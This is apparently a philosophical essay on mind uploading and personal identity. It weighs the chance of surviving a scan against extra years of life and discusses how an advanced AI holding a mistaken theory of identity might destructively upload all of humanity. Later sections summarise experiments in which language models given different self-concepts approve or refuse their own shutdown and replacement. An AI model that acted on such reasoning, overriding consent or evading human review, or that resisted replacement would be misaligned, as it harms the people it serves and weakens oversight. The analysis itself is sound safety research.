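If Helmi's family wrongly believe that a reconstruction is Helmi, nobody dies as a result, because she has been dead since 1996. The opposite mistake could be worse for her. If a reconstruction would be Helmi and her family burn the letters, she loses whatever chance she had of being revived. The loss is more serious for someone whose relatives cremate a brain that could have been preserved. This is some reason to keep the brains and records of the dead, though storage costs money and some people would not want to be revived.

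The false belief would still do harm. Helmi's family would stop grieving for a woman who was still dead, might give her place in the family to a stranger, and would accept invented memories as family history. If the reconstruction were conscious, she would be deceived too, because she would believe that somebody else's childhood was her own. She would also be a person in her own right, so switching her off after discovering the mistake would kill her.

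People who knew Helmi well would be the most likely to notice mistakes, as the friends did in Guo and colleagues' experiment, but fewer of them are alive each year. By the time a superintelligence could attempt to reconstruct her, the reconstruction might meet great-grandchildren who had seen only a photograph of her, and they would probably be about as easy to convince as strangers.

Turchin and Sitelew point out that even a model with no feelings could distress mourners, for example by saying that it was afraid and lonely. Mourners can also lose the model. After Roman Mazurenko died in 2015, his friend Eugenia Kuyda made a chatbot from his messages, but the company behind it later switched to making AI girlfriends and disconnected the chatbot. Turchin and Sitelew list 25 such projects, including models of living people, and judge that 12 have disappeared or will probably disappear when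 their creators die.

A mistake could harm the living as much as it could harm Oskar. Preservation works best when it starts before the brain decays, and Turchin and Chernyakov think cryonics would benefit greatly from *cryothanasia*, or euthanasia followed immediately by preservation. Someone with early Alzheimer's disease would face a much harder choice than a patient with days to live, because the disease destroys the information that preservation is meant to save. Choosing cryothanasia early would mean giving up several good years for nothing if the revived person is someone else. But if the revived person would have been her, waiting could mean that much of her mind is lost before anyone can preserve it.

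Records don't create this pressure, because a person who lives longer can record more. Turchin himself ranks digital immortality third, after extending life and cryonics, and warns against spending too much time or money on it. Someone who took his advice would have no reason to die sooner. The danger is that people who believe they will come back might refuse a painful treatment, or not bother with cryonics, because a model of them already exists. We can only guess how many would do so. The belief would do much less harm if it came at the very end of life, when a dying man might spend a few of his last afternoons dictating memories instead of talking to his family.

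## Choosing whether to upload when the theory of identity is uncertain

Oskar's daughter is forty-five and can expect to live about forty more years. A clinic now offers her a thousand years as an upload. She still gives a probability of 0.4 to the view that an accurate, conscious upload is the original person. Nothing she could observe after anybody's scan would change that probability, so she has to decide while uncertain.

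### What philosophers and brain preservers think

Someone deciding whether to upload might start with expert opinion. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, professional philosophers were asked a question that PhilPeople's *Survey questions* lists as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" About 54% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards death, and about 28% chose survival. The rest were undecided or gave some other answer.

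The organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed the survey. The uploading question was one of sixty extra questions, each of which went to a random sixth of them and to anyone who volunteered to answer more. A typical extra question reached about 1,100 people, many of them volunteers. The question also doesn't specify whether the emulation is conscious, so some people may have chosen death because they thought the emulation would feel nothing. That might help explain why 43.7% favoured a psychological view of identity but far fewer thought people survive uploading. Parfit's teletransporter, which rebuilds a living body, divided the same philosophers more evenly, with 40.1% for death and 35.2% for survival.

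People who work on preserving brains are much more hopeful. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who work in biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them. Of the 46 invited, 22 replied. The survey asked them to imagine an emulation "done optimally" and to consider it "as a revival option for yourself". Thirteen (59%) mostly or fully expected that it would revive them and that their experience would continue. Three (14%) leaned that way, one (5%) was unsure, one (5%) leaned against, and four (18%) mostly or fully expected that it would not revive them.

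The sample is tiny, the respondents know one another, and most had worked in the field for over five years. McKenzie and colleagues also regret combining "mostly" and "fully" in one answer, since most people picked it. Perhaps more surprisingly, nearly a quarter of even this group thought emulation wouldn't bring them back.

One respondent remarked that faithful emulations of enthusiasts would remain enthusiastic about uploading, while those of doubters would be unhappy to learn that they were emulations. So the uploads might simply repeat the originals' disagreement about whether people survive uploading.

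It is also easier to say that an upload would be you than to act on that belief. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents claimed to care as much about the person they would be 200 years from now, after a destructive upload, as about themselves today. The writer found this baffling and asked whether they would really accept a 1% chance of dying today as readily as a 1% chance of that upload dying in 200 years.

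Oskar's daughter cannot get a probability from either survey, because the share of people who believe something is not the chance that it is true. As a rough guide, though, about a third of the philosophers who took a side chose survival, and about three-quarters of the practitioners did, so her own probability of 0.4 lies between the two shares.

### Forty years against a thousand

Suppose she cares only about how many years she can expect to live. If she refuses, she gets 40. If she uploads, she gets 1,000 with probability *p* and none otherwise. The two options are equally good when

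*p* × 1,000 = 40, so *p* = 0.04.

She should therefore upload if she thinks her chance of surviving is better than 4%. If she puts it at 40%, she can expect 400 years, so by this reckoning she should accept a procedure that she thinks will probably kill her. Her neighbour, who has a month to live, breaks even at about 0.008%, or one chance in 12,000 (a twelfth of a year divided by 1,000 years). He should refuse only if he is almost certain that uploading kills people.

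These figures assume that *p* covers everything that could go wrong, not just the theory of identity. If she gives a probability of 0.9 to the upload being accurate and 0.8 to an accurate upload being conscious, her chance of surviving falls from 0.4 to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.29. The figures also assume that the upload runs for a thousand years. If the company running it went bankrupt after fifty, she would need an 80% chance of survival to break even.

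The sum also assumes that a year as an upload is exactly as good as a year of her ordinary life, which she can't check in advance. Bostrom has compared the gap between us and a greatly enhanced mind to the gap between a beetle and us, and *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* argues that we can't imagine such a life before we are enhanced. Life as an upload might even be bad. McKenzie and colleagues mention the danger that someone who doesn't care about your interests could control the system your mind runs on, and they note that this is more worrying if the upload *is* you. If one upload in ten had a life nine times as bad as an ordinary life is good, and the other nine had ordinary lives, the bad lives would cancel out the good ones, and no chance of survival would be high enough to make uploading worthwhile.

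Many people will feel that the sum should include how terrible it is to die. This could change her choice only if dying early is worse than the loss of years alone, because she will eventually die whether or not she uploads, and so will the upload after its thousand years. Suppose she counts each year that the scanner takes from her as six lost years. Failure then counts as a loss of 240 years instead of 40, while success still gains her 960, so she breaks even when the chance of success is 240 ÷ (240 + 960), or 20%.

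Or she may value each extra year less than the one before. If the value of a life grows with the square root of its length, a thousand years are worth only five times as much as forty, and the threshold is 20% again.

| Assumption | Break-even with 40 years left | Break-even with a month left |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 4% | 0.008% |
| Each year lost to the scanner counts six times | 20% | 0.05% |
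| Value grows with the square root of the years | 20% | 0.9% |
| The upload runs for only 50 years | 80% | 0.2% |

Her neighbour should upload on any of these assumptions unless he is nearly certain that uploading would kill him. Her own choice is much less clear, partly because the table leaves out her best alternative.

### Waiting until the end

She could also live out her forty years and go to the clinic when she is dying, as her neighbour is. She would still have her chance at the thousand years.

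If she waits, she might die suddenly, or lose much of her mind to dementia, before anyone could scan her. Suppose the chance of that is 10%. Waiting then gains her 40 years for certain but reduces her expected years as an upload by a tenth, or 0.1 × 1,000 × *p* years. The gain and the loss are equal when *p* = 0.4.

So the option of waiting raises her threshold from 4% to 40%, further than a strong fear of early death did. Someone who put the chance of survival at a third, like the philosophers who took a side, should wait. Someone who put it at three-quarters, like the practitioners, should go now. And if the risk of missing the scan were below 4%, even someone who was certain of surviving should wait, because forty biological years would be worth more than the small chance of losing the rest. (This assumes that the offer will still be open, and that she can earn a living among faster minds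 in the meantime.)

### Agar's wager

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks almost nobody should upload. He calls his argument Searle's Wager, after John Searle and Pascal's wager, the argument that anyone unsure whether God exists should bet on belief because the possible reward is infinite.

Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass him notes in Chinese, and he looks up the symbols and copies out the answers the book prescribes. He seems fluent to the people outside, but he doesn't understand the notes or his answers. Searle concluded that computers also handle symbols without understanding them, and so can't think. If he is right, an upload has no conscious mind. Agar's wager is therefore about consciousness rather than identity, but it has the same form if we replace "the upload won't be conscious" with "the upload won't be me".

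The wager has four outcomes. If you refuse to upload, you live whether Searle is right or wrong, and you can still have any improvements that leave your brain intact. If you upload, you live and become far more intelligent if Searle is wrong, but you die if he is right. Agar wrote in *Humanity's End* that the wager requires only that the probability of Searle being right isn't zero.

Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objected that nobody could live by such a rule, because too many ordinary actions, such as crossing the road, might cause death. John Danaher, writing for the ethics institute IEET, describes one of Levy's more awkward examples. Agar accepts replacing parts of the brain with better artificial ones, but this is safe only if the brain is divided into fairly separate modules. That theory could be false too, in which case the implants might end someone's consciousness. Levy also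 thought uploading was less likely to be fatal than Agar supposed.

According to Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar conceded in his reply to Levy that the size of the risk matters, since the gains and losses are finite, unlike those in Pascal's wager. But he argued that the risk is still large enough to justify refusing to upload. His reason was that when intelligent people with the same evidence and no ulterior motive disagree with us, we should take seriously the possibility that they are right. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), Agar argues that even someone who is 80% confident that computers can think, and would defend the claim vigorously in a seminar, should refuse to upload because of the 20% chance that computers can't.

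By the simple calculation this is far too cautious, since 80% is twenty times the 4% threshold. A 20% doubt would be enough reason not to upload only if an uploaded life were worth less than 1.25 times the life it replaced. Agar thinks it would be, because he expects medicine to reach what the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey calls longevity escape velocity, when new treatments add more than a year to people's life expectancy every year. He thinks this is easier than uploading and will probably come first, so anyone deciding whether to upload would already have centuries of healthy life to lose.

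He also doubts that the extra intelligence would be worth much to us. Most people would prefer a one in ten chance of winning a million dollars to a one in a thousand chance of winning a hundred million, although the average winnings are the same, because a million already buys most of what they want. Similarly, a long and healthy life with a better memory would satisfy most of our present desires. Becoming a million times more intelligent might even destroy some of those desires, such as a parent's wish to look after a child.

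Levy replied that this depends on what you already have. A multimillionaire may well prefer a small chance of a huge fortune to another million, and people who already have long, enhanced lives might feel the same about uploading. Agar answered that we can't take up their point of view until we have what they have. Levy seems right, though, because the people deciding would already have that point of view.

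Danaher finds a similar confusion about time in the argument from medicine. The likelihood that life extension will arrive before uploading matters to us now, but a person deciding whether to upload will know whether it has arrived. If it hasn't, and she is dying, uploading may be her only chance of survival. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for the terminally ill, so his wager is an argument about healthy people with good alternatives.

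To show how cautious we should be, Agar imagines an omniscient being who offers you a bet on all your main philosophical beliefs. You win a little money if they are true and die if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he wouldn't stake his life on it. Danaher objects that this thought experiment only restates the wager. The prize is also suspiciously small, since someone might reasonably take a risk for another thousand years of life that she would refuse for fifty dollars.

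Modesty doesn't support Agar's side in any case, because if believers in uploading should take pessimists seriously, pessimists should take believers seriously too. A 20% or 30% chance of survival is well above many of the thresholds in the table.

A doubt can help someone choose whether to upload only if it bears differently on the two options. *1% Skepticism* (Schwitzgebel, 2015) defends giving about a 1% probability to the possibility that some radically sceptical scenario is true, such as that we are dreaming or living in a simulation. Oskar's daughter might likewise give 1% to the idea that people die whenever they fall asleep. That shouldn't count against uploading, because if it were true, she would die tonight whether she uploaded or not.

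### Everyone or no one

Suppose that all eight billion people in the world are about to upload, and everyone agrees that there is a 70% chance that people survive it. If the only uncertainty is which theory of identity is true, either all of them will survive or none will. Multiplying eight billion by 70% gives 5.6 billion survivors, but that is an average over the two possible outcomes.

That would be right for a surgical operation that kills 30% of patients at random. The deaths would be largely independent, and with so many patients, the number of survivors would almost certainly be within a few hundred thousand of 5.6 billion. But the 30% risk in uploading is a doubt about a theory. If the theory is true, it is true of every patient, and all eight billion survive. If it is false, none do. There is a 70% chance of the first outcome, a 30% chance of the second, and no chance at all of 5.6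 billion survivors. (Scanning errors could still kill some people at random, but that is a separate risk.)

The two procedures are equally dangerous for each person, so anyone who would accept a 30% risk from the surgeon has the same selfish reason to accept it from the scanner. Eight billion people could therefore each make a sensible choice and together run a 30% risk that none of them survives.

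Whether a 30% chance that everyone dies is worse than the certain loss of 2.4 billion people depends on what we think is bad about these deaths. The average number of deaths is the same, so if deaths simply add up, we should be indifferent. A planner might even prefer the scanner because it gives a 70% chance that nobody dies. If everyone did die, the uploads would still carry on the future, but nobody from before would be left to mourn the dead or change course.

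### Keeping some people back

A society could keep part of its population biological, much as an investor who can't tell which company will fail divides her money among several. If 10%, or 800 million people, stayed as they are, they would survive even if uploading turned out to kill those who chose it.

This protection greatly reduces the expected years of life. On the earlier assumptions, each person who stays behind gives up an expected 700 years as an upload and keeps 40, so keeping back 800 million people loses an expected 528 billion years. Someone who only wanted to maximise years of life would therefore not do it. In this respect it differs from dividing money among investments with equal expected returns, which reduces risk without lowering the expected total. Keeping people back makes sense as insurance for those who think that losing everyone would be worse than the sum of the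 individual deaths.

If the people kept back may upload when they are dying, the expected loss falls from 528 billion years to 24 billion, assuming the same 10% risk of missing the scan. But a reserve whose members upload in old age lasts only one lifetime unless they have biological children, who will face the same choice.

A society might not have to force anyone to forgo uploading to ensure that some people survive if it turns out to mean death. People disagree about uploading, and those who think it means death would presumably refuse. As long as they could refuse and still make a decent living, some people would survive even if uploading killed everyone who chose it. Competition from faster minds would reduce the number who refuse, and a single authority that acted for everyone on one theory would remove this protection entirely.

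The reserve would also be exposed to dangers that uploads could escape. Mandik (2015), in *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, retells part of a 1997 novel by Greg Egan, in which radiation from colliding neutron stars is about to reach the Earth. The uploads offer to scan the remaining biological humans. The humans refuse because they don't believe that anybody survives scanning, and the radiation kills them all. Like the neighbour with a month to live, they would soon die anyway, so refusing made sense only if they were practically certain that scanning would not save them or had some other objection to life as an upload.

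Like Hanson, Mandik argues that believing in uploading gives a Darwinian advantage, whether or not the belief is true. Whether that gives anyone a reason to hold the belief is, for him, a separate question. It seems a poor reason for Oskar's daughter, because if uploads are new people, the belief benefits the uploads who inherit it but leads the original person to their death. Still, the story shows that a society is safer with both kinds of people, because the biological people would survive if the belief were false and the uploads would survive if the Earth became uninhabitable.

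### The cost of delay

Refusing to upload out of caution can also lead to a death that uploading would have prevented. In an essay for the Brain Preservation Foundation, Kenneth Hayworth imagines our grandchildren a century from now asking in disbelief why their grandparents turned down a technology that could have saved them.

The United Nations estimates that about 62 million people now die each year, or roughly 170,000 a day. If uploading worked and could reach all of them, each year of delay would mean 62 million avoidable deaths. At a 70% chance that it works, the expected number is about 43 million a year, and at the daughter's 40% it is about 25 million. The real figures would be lower, because many people die suddenly or far from any clinic, and others would refuse. But if uploading works and could reach even one in ten, a decade's delay would still mean about 62 million avoidable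 deaths.

The two mistakes can be compared in years of life. If eight billion people with forty years left each upload at once, and there is a 30% chance that this kills them, the expected loss is 96 billion years. If everyone's access is delayed by a year, the 62 million people who die in that time each lose a 70% chance of a thousand years, an expected loss of about 43 billion years. On these assumptions, a delay of slightly more than two years loses as many expected years as uploading everyone at once. Since people would not learn which theory is true by waiting for evidence from uploads, a delay is useful only if they spend it improving the scans, the tests or the arguments.

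A society could offer uploading to people who are dying and encourage healthy people to wait, instead of uploading everyone now or making everyone wait. Delay harms almost exclusively people who are about to die, while nearly all the harm from uploading too soon falls on people who aren't, so this policy would avoid most of both harms. The 62 million deaths a year are a good argument for offering uploading to the dying, but a very weak one for rushing people who are healthy.

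Before uploading exists, preserving brains could similarly make delay less harmful, because a well-preserved brain can be kept until both the technology and the philosophy have advanced. McKenzie and colleagues' respondents gave, on average, a 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive people preserved by 2025. Their profession inclines them to optimism, and they were told to assume that the storage organisations would last. Multiplied by the daughter's 0.4, their figure would give a preserved person about a 25% chance of coming back.

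Public pressure would probably push towards uploading whether or not people survived it, because wrongly refusing would be the more visible mistake. A society that made that mistake would hold 62 million funerals a year, and the bereaved would keep asking whether the refusal was right. If it wrongly uploaded everyone instead, there would be no funerals to make people question the decision.

### Whether there is anything to be uncertain about

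In a forum discussion of Agar's article *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, one commenter dismissed attempts to give a probability to whether you would "really go on" or be replaced, calling this "a fundamentally confused question".

Giving a probability to a theory of identity can make sense even though the theory is already true or false. People give probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, and to how a coin under a cup has landed. In both cases there is an answer, and the probability measures how unsure they are of it. Mandik separates those who think the dispute about uploading has an answer nobody can know from those who think it is merely a dispute about words. The daughter's 0.4 makes sense if the first group is right, though she will never learn whether she was lucky. If the second group is right, her 0.4 isn't the probability of anything. Agar's omniscient being would then have to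 call off the bet, because it would know everything about the scan and still have no result to announce.

The second view is close to Parfit's, and McKenzie and colleagues note that 7.5% of the philosophers asked about the teletransporter in 2020 said there is no fact of the matter. So Oskar's daughter should probably allow that this view may be right.

She can do that by dividing her uncertainty among three possibilities. Suppose she assigns a probability of 0.3 to surviving, 0.45 to dying, and 0.25 to there being no fact about whether she survives. In the last case, she has to decide how much she cares about the upload's future. If she cares about it half as much as her own, the offer is worth 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.425, times as much as a certain thousand years, and she can use that figure in the rest of her calculation.

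But that 0.425 is only partly a probability. It combines a guess about the world, which a good argument might correct, with a decision about what to care about, which may have no correct answer. If she cared fully about the upload, the figure would be 0.55, and if she didn't care at all it would be 0.3. With the threshold for waiting at 40%, she would upload now in the first case and wait in the second. Two people could therefore agree about every fact and every theory and still rationally choose differently, because they care about the upload to different degrees.

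A conventionalist goes further and says that our practices partly *determine* who is who. The chess club that reopened after the war may be the same club because its members, its creditors and the chess federation all treat it as the same. If the law, the families and the uploads all treat uploads as the original people, perhaps they are. On this view, a society that had settled on this convention could not be making the mistake described in the argument about mass uploading.

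It would be strange if custom alone could decide who survives. Suppose a law declared that everyone who dies lives on as their eldest nephew. Oskar would rightly not be comforted. A sensible conventionalist will say that custom can decide only between candidates that are already closely enough connected to the original. But whether an upload is close enough is much the same question as whether the original person survives uploading, and people can be wrong about it. They can also be wrong about conventionalism itself, so a society that adopted it because it was reassuring would still be relying on an uncertain theory.

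If some form of it is true, however, some of the eight billion people might survive uploading and others might not, because conventions can differ between communities and perhaps between individuals. Hayworth thinks that each of us has to choose which self to identify with, and one of McKenzie and colleagues' respondents wrote that "Identity is as identity does." On a view like that, two people could go through the same machine, and the one who had always thought of herself as a pattern would survive, while the one who had thought of himself as a living body would not. Volunteers would then be fairly safe, and the people in most danger would be those whom someone else had decided to upload.

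## What an advanced AI would do with a mistaken theory of identity

Oskar's daughter can still refuse to upload. She might lose that choice if people put an AI far more capable than themselves in charge of looking after everyone. The AI would need some theory of who counts as the same person, and it could act on that theory for the whole population at once.

### How a helpful AI could upload everyone

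Suppose people give the AI the goal of keeping everyone alive and well. It has no hidden aims, and it can make accurate, conscious uploads. It could still go wrong as follows:

1. To tell whether it is succeeding, the AI keeps a register of all eight billion people and adopts a rule for deciding who is still alive.
2. It compares ways of protecting them. Bodies age, fall ill and need farmland, while uploads don't age and can restart from a saved copy after an accident.
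3. By its rule, an accurate upload is the same person as the original, so uploading somebody doesn't count as a death.
4. It scans everyone, which destroys their brains, and starts the uploads.
5. It checks the register, finds eight billion people alive and happy, and regards its goal as met.

If an upload is a new person, the AI has killed everyone it was supposed to look after. It couldn't learn this from anything the uploads tell it, for the same reason that their reports couldn't help Oskar's daughter.

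The crucial mistake is in the rule for deciding who is alive, and people would probably not notice it when the AI adopted the rule. In ordinary life, a person's body, brain, memories and character stay together, so a rule based on the living organism and a rule based on memory give almost the same answers. People could compare the AI's register of who is alive with millions of births and funerals and find no errors. The two rules would give clearly different answers only when the AI considered uploading, and people would have no agreed answer to check them against.

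The claim that uploads need fewer resources is an assumption about future computers. It is false of present ones, since simulating a mouse's cortex took one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. But the AI might prefer uploads just because they are safer, even if they used more resources. Suppose it stores each upload in three places, each with an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and replaces any lost copy. It would lose all three copies in the same year only about once in a million years (0.01³). By comparison, a biological person who never aged, but had a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal accident each year, would live about 2,000 years on average.

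This comparison already depends on a theory of identity. If a fire destroys the computer running Oskar's upload, and the AI restarts him from a copy in another country, the copy has protected him only if the restarted upload is Oskar. If copies are always new people, an AI that believes otherwise would wrongly conclude both that people survive uploading and that spare copies make them much safer afterwards.

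The AI wouldn't need to be confident of its theory. If only expected years count, uploading broke even for Oskar's daughter at a 4% chance of survival. If uploads last a million years instead of a thousand, the break-even chance falls to 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. An AI that only added up expected years of life would therefore upload everyone even if it thought uploading was almost certainly fatal.

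Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* includes this sort of reasoning among the ways a well-meaning AI could kill people. It warns that very unlikely outcomes with enormous value could dominate an AI's decisions. Another of its examples is an AI that comes to believe in an afterlife and kills everyone to send them to paradise. An AI with a mistaken theory of identity would make much the same error, except that eight billion uploads would exist afterward and could approve of what it had done.

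### Where somebody could stop it

If uploading kills people, an AI with a correct theory of identity would not plan to scan anyone, provided its goal was to keep particular people alive. But an AI told to produce as much happiness as possible could know that the uploads were new people and go ahead anyway, because total happiness would not fall. Correcting such an AI's theory would make no difference, so its makers would have to change its goal.

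A rule against scanning anyone without consent would protect those who refused, even if the AI was certain they were wrong. Many people might refuse, since most of the philosophers who took a side in the 2020 survey thought that uploading means death. But the rule wouldn't protect people who shared the AI's mistake, and an AI that was much better at arguing than humans could probably persuade most of those who would otherwise refuse.

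Human reviewers would have to act before the scanning, because afterwards everyone left to review the decision would be an upload. They would also need to know what the plan physically involves. If the AI described the plan as "no deaths and a million years of life each", it would look excellent. The same plan might worry them more if the AI said it would destroy eight billion living brains and then start eight billion programs. Reviewers who already believed in uploading might approve the plan under either description.

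### Zombies and conscious strangers

Turchin and Denkenberger also discuss an AI that makes a subtle mistake about what would really be good for people. It might upload everyone without preserving consciousness, replacing the human race with philosophical zombies. They think this could be likely if the AI has no experiences of its own, or if its makers deny that experiences exist.

Neither condition would be enough by itself. If functionalists are right, an accurate emulation is conscious whatever its makers believe. An AI without experiences could learn from human writing that people care about having them, just as someone born blind can know that a friend would hate to lose her sight.

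The danger would be greater if the AI didn't make accurate emulations. An AI that considered only behaviour might replace people with imitations, perhaps much better versions of the language model that Turchin made of himself. These would answer its questions as the originals would have, and running them would take far less computing power than emulating a brain.

The uploads in this scenario aren't conscious, but they could fail to be the same people as the originals even if they were all conscious. An AI with a perfect test for consciousness could reject every upload that failed it and still have killed all the originals. The test might even make everyone more confident in the procedure.

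### Counting uploads as survivors

People who write about AI safety sometimes assume an answer to the identity question without saying so. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* sorts the possible outcomes of powerful AI into five levels. In the worst, called "Lone wolf", at least one human being survives, "for example, as an upload". In the second, a group of people survives and may be able to rebuild. The third is a world that prevents catastrophe by banning AI. The fourth is a world much like ours in which AI cures diseases and ageing. In the fifth, AI does the greatest possible good for humans.

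Turchin and Denkenberger call the two lowest levels of the scale unacceptable because they would involve terrible suffering and probably extinction. They do not recommend that an AI save one person as an upload. But if an upload is always a new person, the one person they count as surviving has not survived. An outcome with eight billion contented uploads could belong at the top of the scale if they are the same people as before, but it falls below the bottom if they are new people, because not even one human being has survived.

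Death counts have the same ambiguity. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) defines a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and cause at least ten million deaths. Uploading the whole population would cause either eight billion deaths or none, depending on the theory of identity. The paper also lists merging with machines among the most promising medium-term responses to the dangers of AI. If merging went as far as full uploading, a government that wrongly believed people survive the process could adopt it as a safety measure and cause a catastrophe without recording any deaths.

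Sauchelli points out that if some AIs could be some of "us", a future in which only those AIs survive might not count as our extinction. This is a reasonable point about the word "extinction", but an AI shouldn't be able to meet its safety target by taking one side in a philosophical dispute. Its makers could reduce this danger by requiring it to report the numbers of living human bodies, working biological brains and running uploads separately. People who disagreed about identity could then agree on what the AI had done or proposed to do.

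### What language models say about people and copies

If nobody chooses a theory of identity for an AI, it may pick one up from its training. Today's language models learn from human writing, and researchers have begun to question them about personal identity.

*How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* reports an informal test from early 2025, which used the main questions from the philosophers' survey. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 all chose a psychological view of identity, which fewer than half of the philosophers had favoured. Three of them answered that a person survives the teletransporter. GPT-4o answered that the original dies and the new body is a replica. (This need not be inconsistent, because some psychological theories require the same brain, but GPT-4o didn't give that reason.)

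The test is weak evidence. It collected one set of answers from each of four models, all of which newer models have since replaced. The prompt was worded hypothetically ("if you had opinions"), and none of the questions were about uploading.

The philosopher David Freeborn ran a similar exercise, described in Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, and found that models from different companies often agreed on questions that divide philosophers. He cautions against calling their answers beliefs, since a model may be playing a role and may change its answers under pressure. Still, the agreement matters if people hope that several AIs will check one another's plans. Models that had learned the same theory from similar text could all approve the same mistake, so their agreement would add little evidence that a plan was sound.

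*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) quotes a conversation in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote that each conversation brings a new "me" into existence. The user had started with a prompt meant to get round the model's restrictions, so the answer may reflect the conversation more than any settled view.

Philosophers haven't settled the matter either. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which of the things associated with a language model, if any, is a mind. One of their three leading candidates is, roughly, the instance of the model that carries on a particular conversation. The other two are personas, the characters a model takes on, with one belonging to a single instance and the other to the model as a whole.

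The most relevant experiment is by Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They trained separate versions of five openly available models to give different answers to what "I" refers to. In one version of each model, "I" referred to the model's *weights*, the file of numbers that training produces. In others, it referred to a single running process, a whole family of related models, a goal, or a set of preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues that explained what the model was and when it would cease to exist, but never mentioned what it should want or do.

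Hao and Ho then described to each model another deployment, identical to its own but running elsewhere, and asked whether the two were the same individual. They also asked whether the model would approve a plan to shut it down, delete its parameters and give its work to that duplicate or to an unrelated system. The table gives the average percentages across the five models.

| What the model learned that it was | Called the duplicate "me" | Approved replacement by the duplicate | Approved replacement by an unrelated system |
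|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | Under 1 | 47 | 58 |
| Its weights | 70 | 74 | 18 |
| Its family of models | 39 | 74 | 28 |
| Its goal | 80 | 95 | 52 |
| Its preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 |
| One running process | 0 | 11 | 5 |

Replacement by the duplicate closely resembles destructive uploading, since one thing ends and an exact copy carries on. The versions that learned they were weights usually accepted replacement, although in another test the same training had made the models more likely to refuse the deletion of every copy of their parameters. The versions that learned they were a single process mostly refused to be replaced, even by a duplicate. In their dialogues, nobody had told any of the versions which plans to approve.

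This supports one step in the story about the helpful AI. A statement about what counts as the same individual can change which acts an AI accepts as harmless, even if nobody intends it as an instruction. The effect might also carry over to later models. When Hao and Ho let the trained versions adjust a successor's training, those versions chose to give extra weight to their own view of the self in 67% to 88% of answers.

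But all these scenarios were about the models themselves, so the results don't show how a model would treat people. A model could be right that deleting one of two identical files loses nothing, and also recognise that humans may be different. Hao and Ho compare the weights view with animalism, but a file that can run on many machines at once is much more like a novel than an organism. The models also made choices only in hypothetical situations. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, and one of the untrained models gave a decision in just 20 of 64 answers about the duplicate, so the averages in the top row are less reliable than they look.

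A more direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could put the same trained versions in charge of an imaginary hospital and have each one choose between keeping patients on expensive life support and uploading them without asking. If the versions that accept duplicates of themselves also uploaded more patients, that would be evidence that a model's view of its own identity affects how it treats humans.

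### Building in a theory

The makers of an advanced AI could choose its theory of personal identity rather than leave it to chance, but they would then have to be right about a question philosophers have disagreed about since Locke.

Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat a warning that every moral theory proposed so far would have bad results if a superintelligent machine put it into practice. A machine told to satisfy people's preferences, for example, might alter their brains so that they wanted only what was easy to provide.

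Theories of identity can also have strange consequences, which a philosopher can accept without acting on them but an AI might enforce. If the AI held that a person lasts only as long as an unbroken stream of experience, it might ban general anaesthetics. If it held Nozick's closest-continuer theory, it might refuse to start a dying man's upload until his body was dead, so that the body couldn't rival the upload as his closest continuer. And if it held universalism, on which all conscious beings are one self, it might conclude that keeping one person alive was enough to keep everyone alive.

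The AI's makers could choose a strict rule under which a person is alive only while the same human organism is living and the same brain is working. This would prevent the AI from killing people by uploading them in the mistaken belief that they would survive. But if people do survive uploading, the AI would count each successful upload as a death.

### Asking what people would want on reflection

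Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed in 2004 that an AI should follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. Roughly, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had longer to discuss it, and would act where those wishes agreed.

The makers would then not need to know whether people survive uploading. If there is an argument good enough to change Oskar's daughter's credence of 0.4, a better-informed version of her would probably have found it. If there isn't, the AI could still work out how she would want to act while uncertain, and might conclude that she would rather wait to upload until she was dying.

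Turchin and Denkenberger list several ways in which this could fail. People's improved wishes might not agree, or the AI might settle on the wishes of one particular group. It might also do people good in ways they can't understand and don't want, so that they live like pets or children. Disagreement is less serious for uploading than for some other questions, because each person could have their own answer. But the AI would still have to decide some things for everyone, such as how much land and energy to reserve for people with bodies.

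An advanced AI would also have to decide whose wishes count, and Turchin and Denkenberger warn that it could misunderstand who belongs to the class of "humans". If it gave every upload a vote, one person with a million copies could outvote a city. But if uploads are the original people, giving them no vote would ignore the wishes of people who had survived uploading.

The method of prediction could also raise the identity problem. To find out what Oskar's daughter would think after a hundred years of study, the AI might run a very detailed model of her. If the model was detailed enough to be conscious, the AI would have uploaded her before knowing whether she wanted to upload. It would then have to decide whether switching the model off would kill anyone.

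### Keeping the question open

An AI could instead treat the question as unsettled and avoid irreversible acts. It might leave healthy people alone, improve its scanning methods on animals, and preserve the brains of dying people who had asked for it.

Uncertainty alone would not make the AI this cautious, since an AI that added up expected years would upload everyone at odds of 1 in 25,000. Its makers would have to give it a firm rule, and they would need to avoid the word "irreversible", because its meaning depends on the theory of identity. An AI that thought people were patterns could say that a destructive scan was reversible as long as it kept the file. A rule against destroying a living human brain without the person's consent is harder to reinterpret.

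Waiting also has irreversible results, because people whom uploading might have saved would go on dying. Preserving their brains would reduce this loss but not remove it.

The makers would also have to say when the AI may stop waiting. No observation will settle whether people survive uploading, so an AI that waited for proof might wait forever. If it only had to be confident, the makers would be relying on it to reason well.

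### Making the AI better at philosophy first

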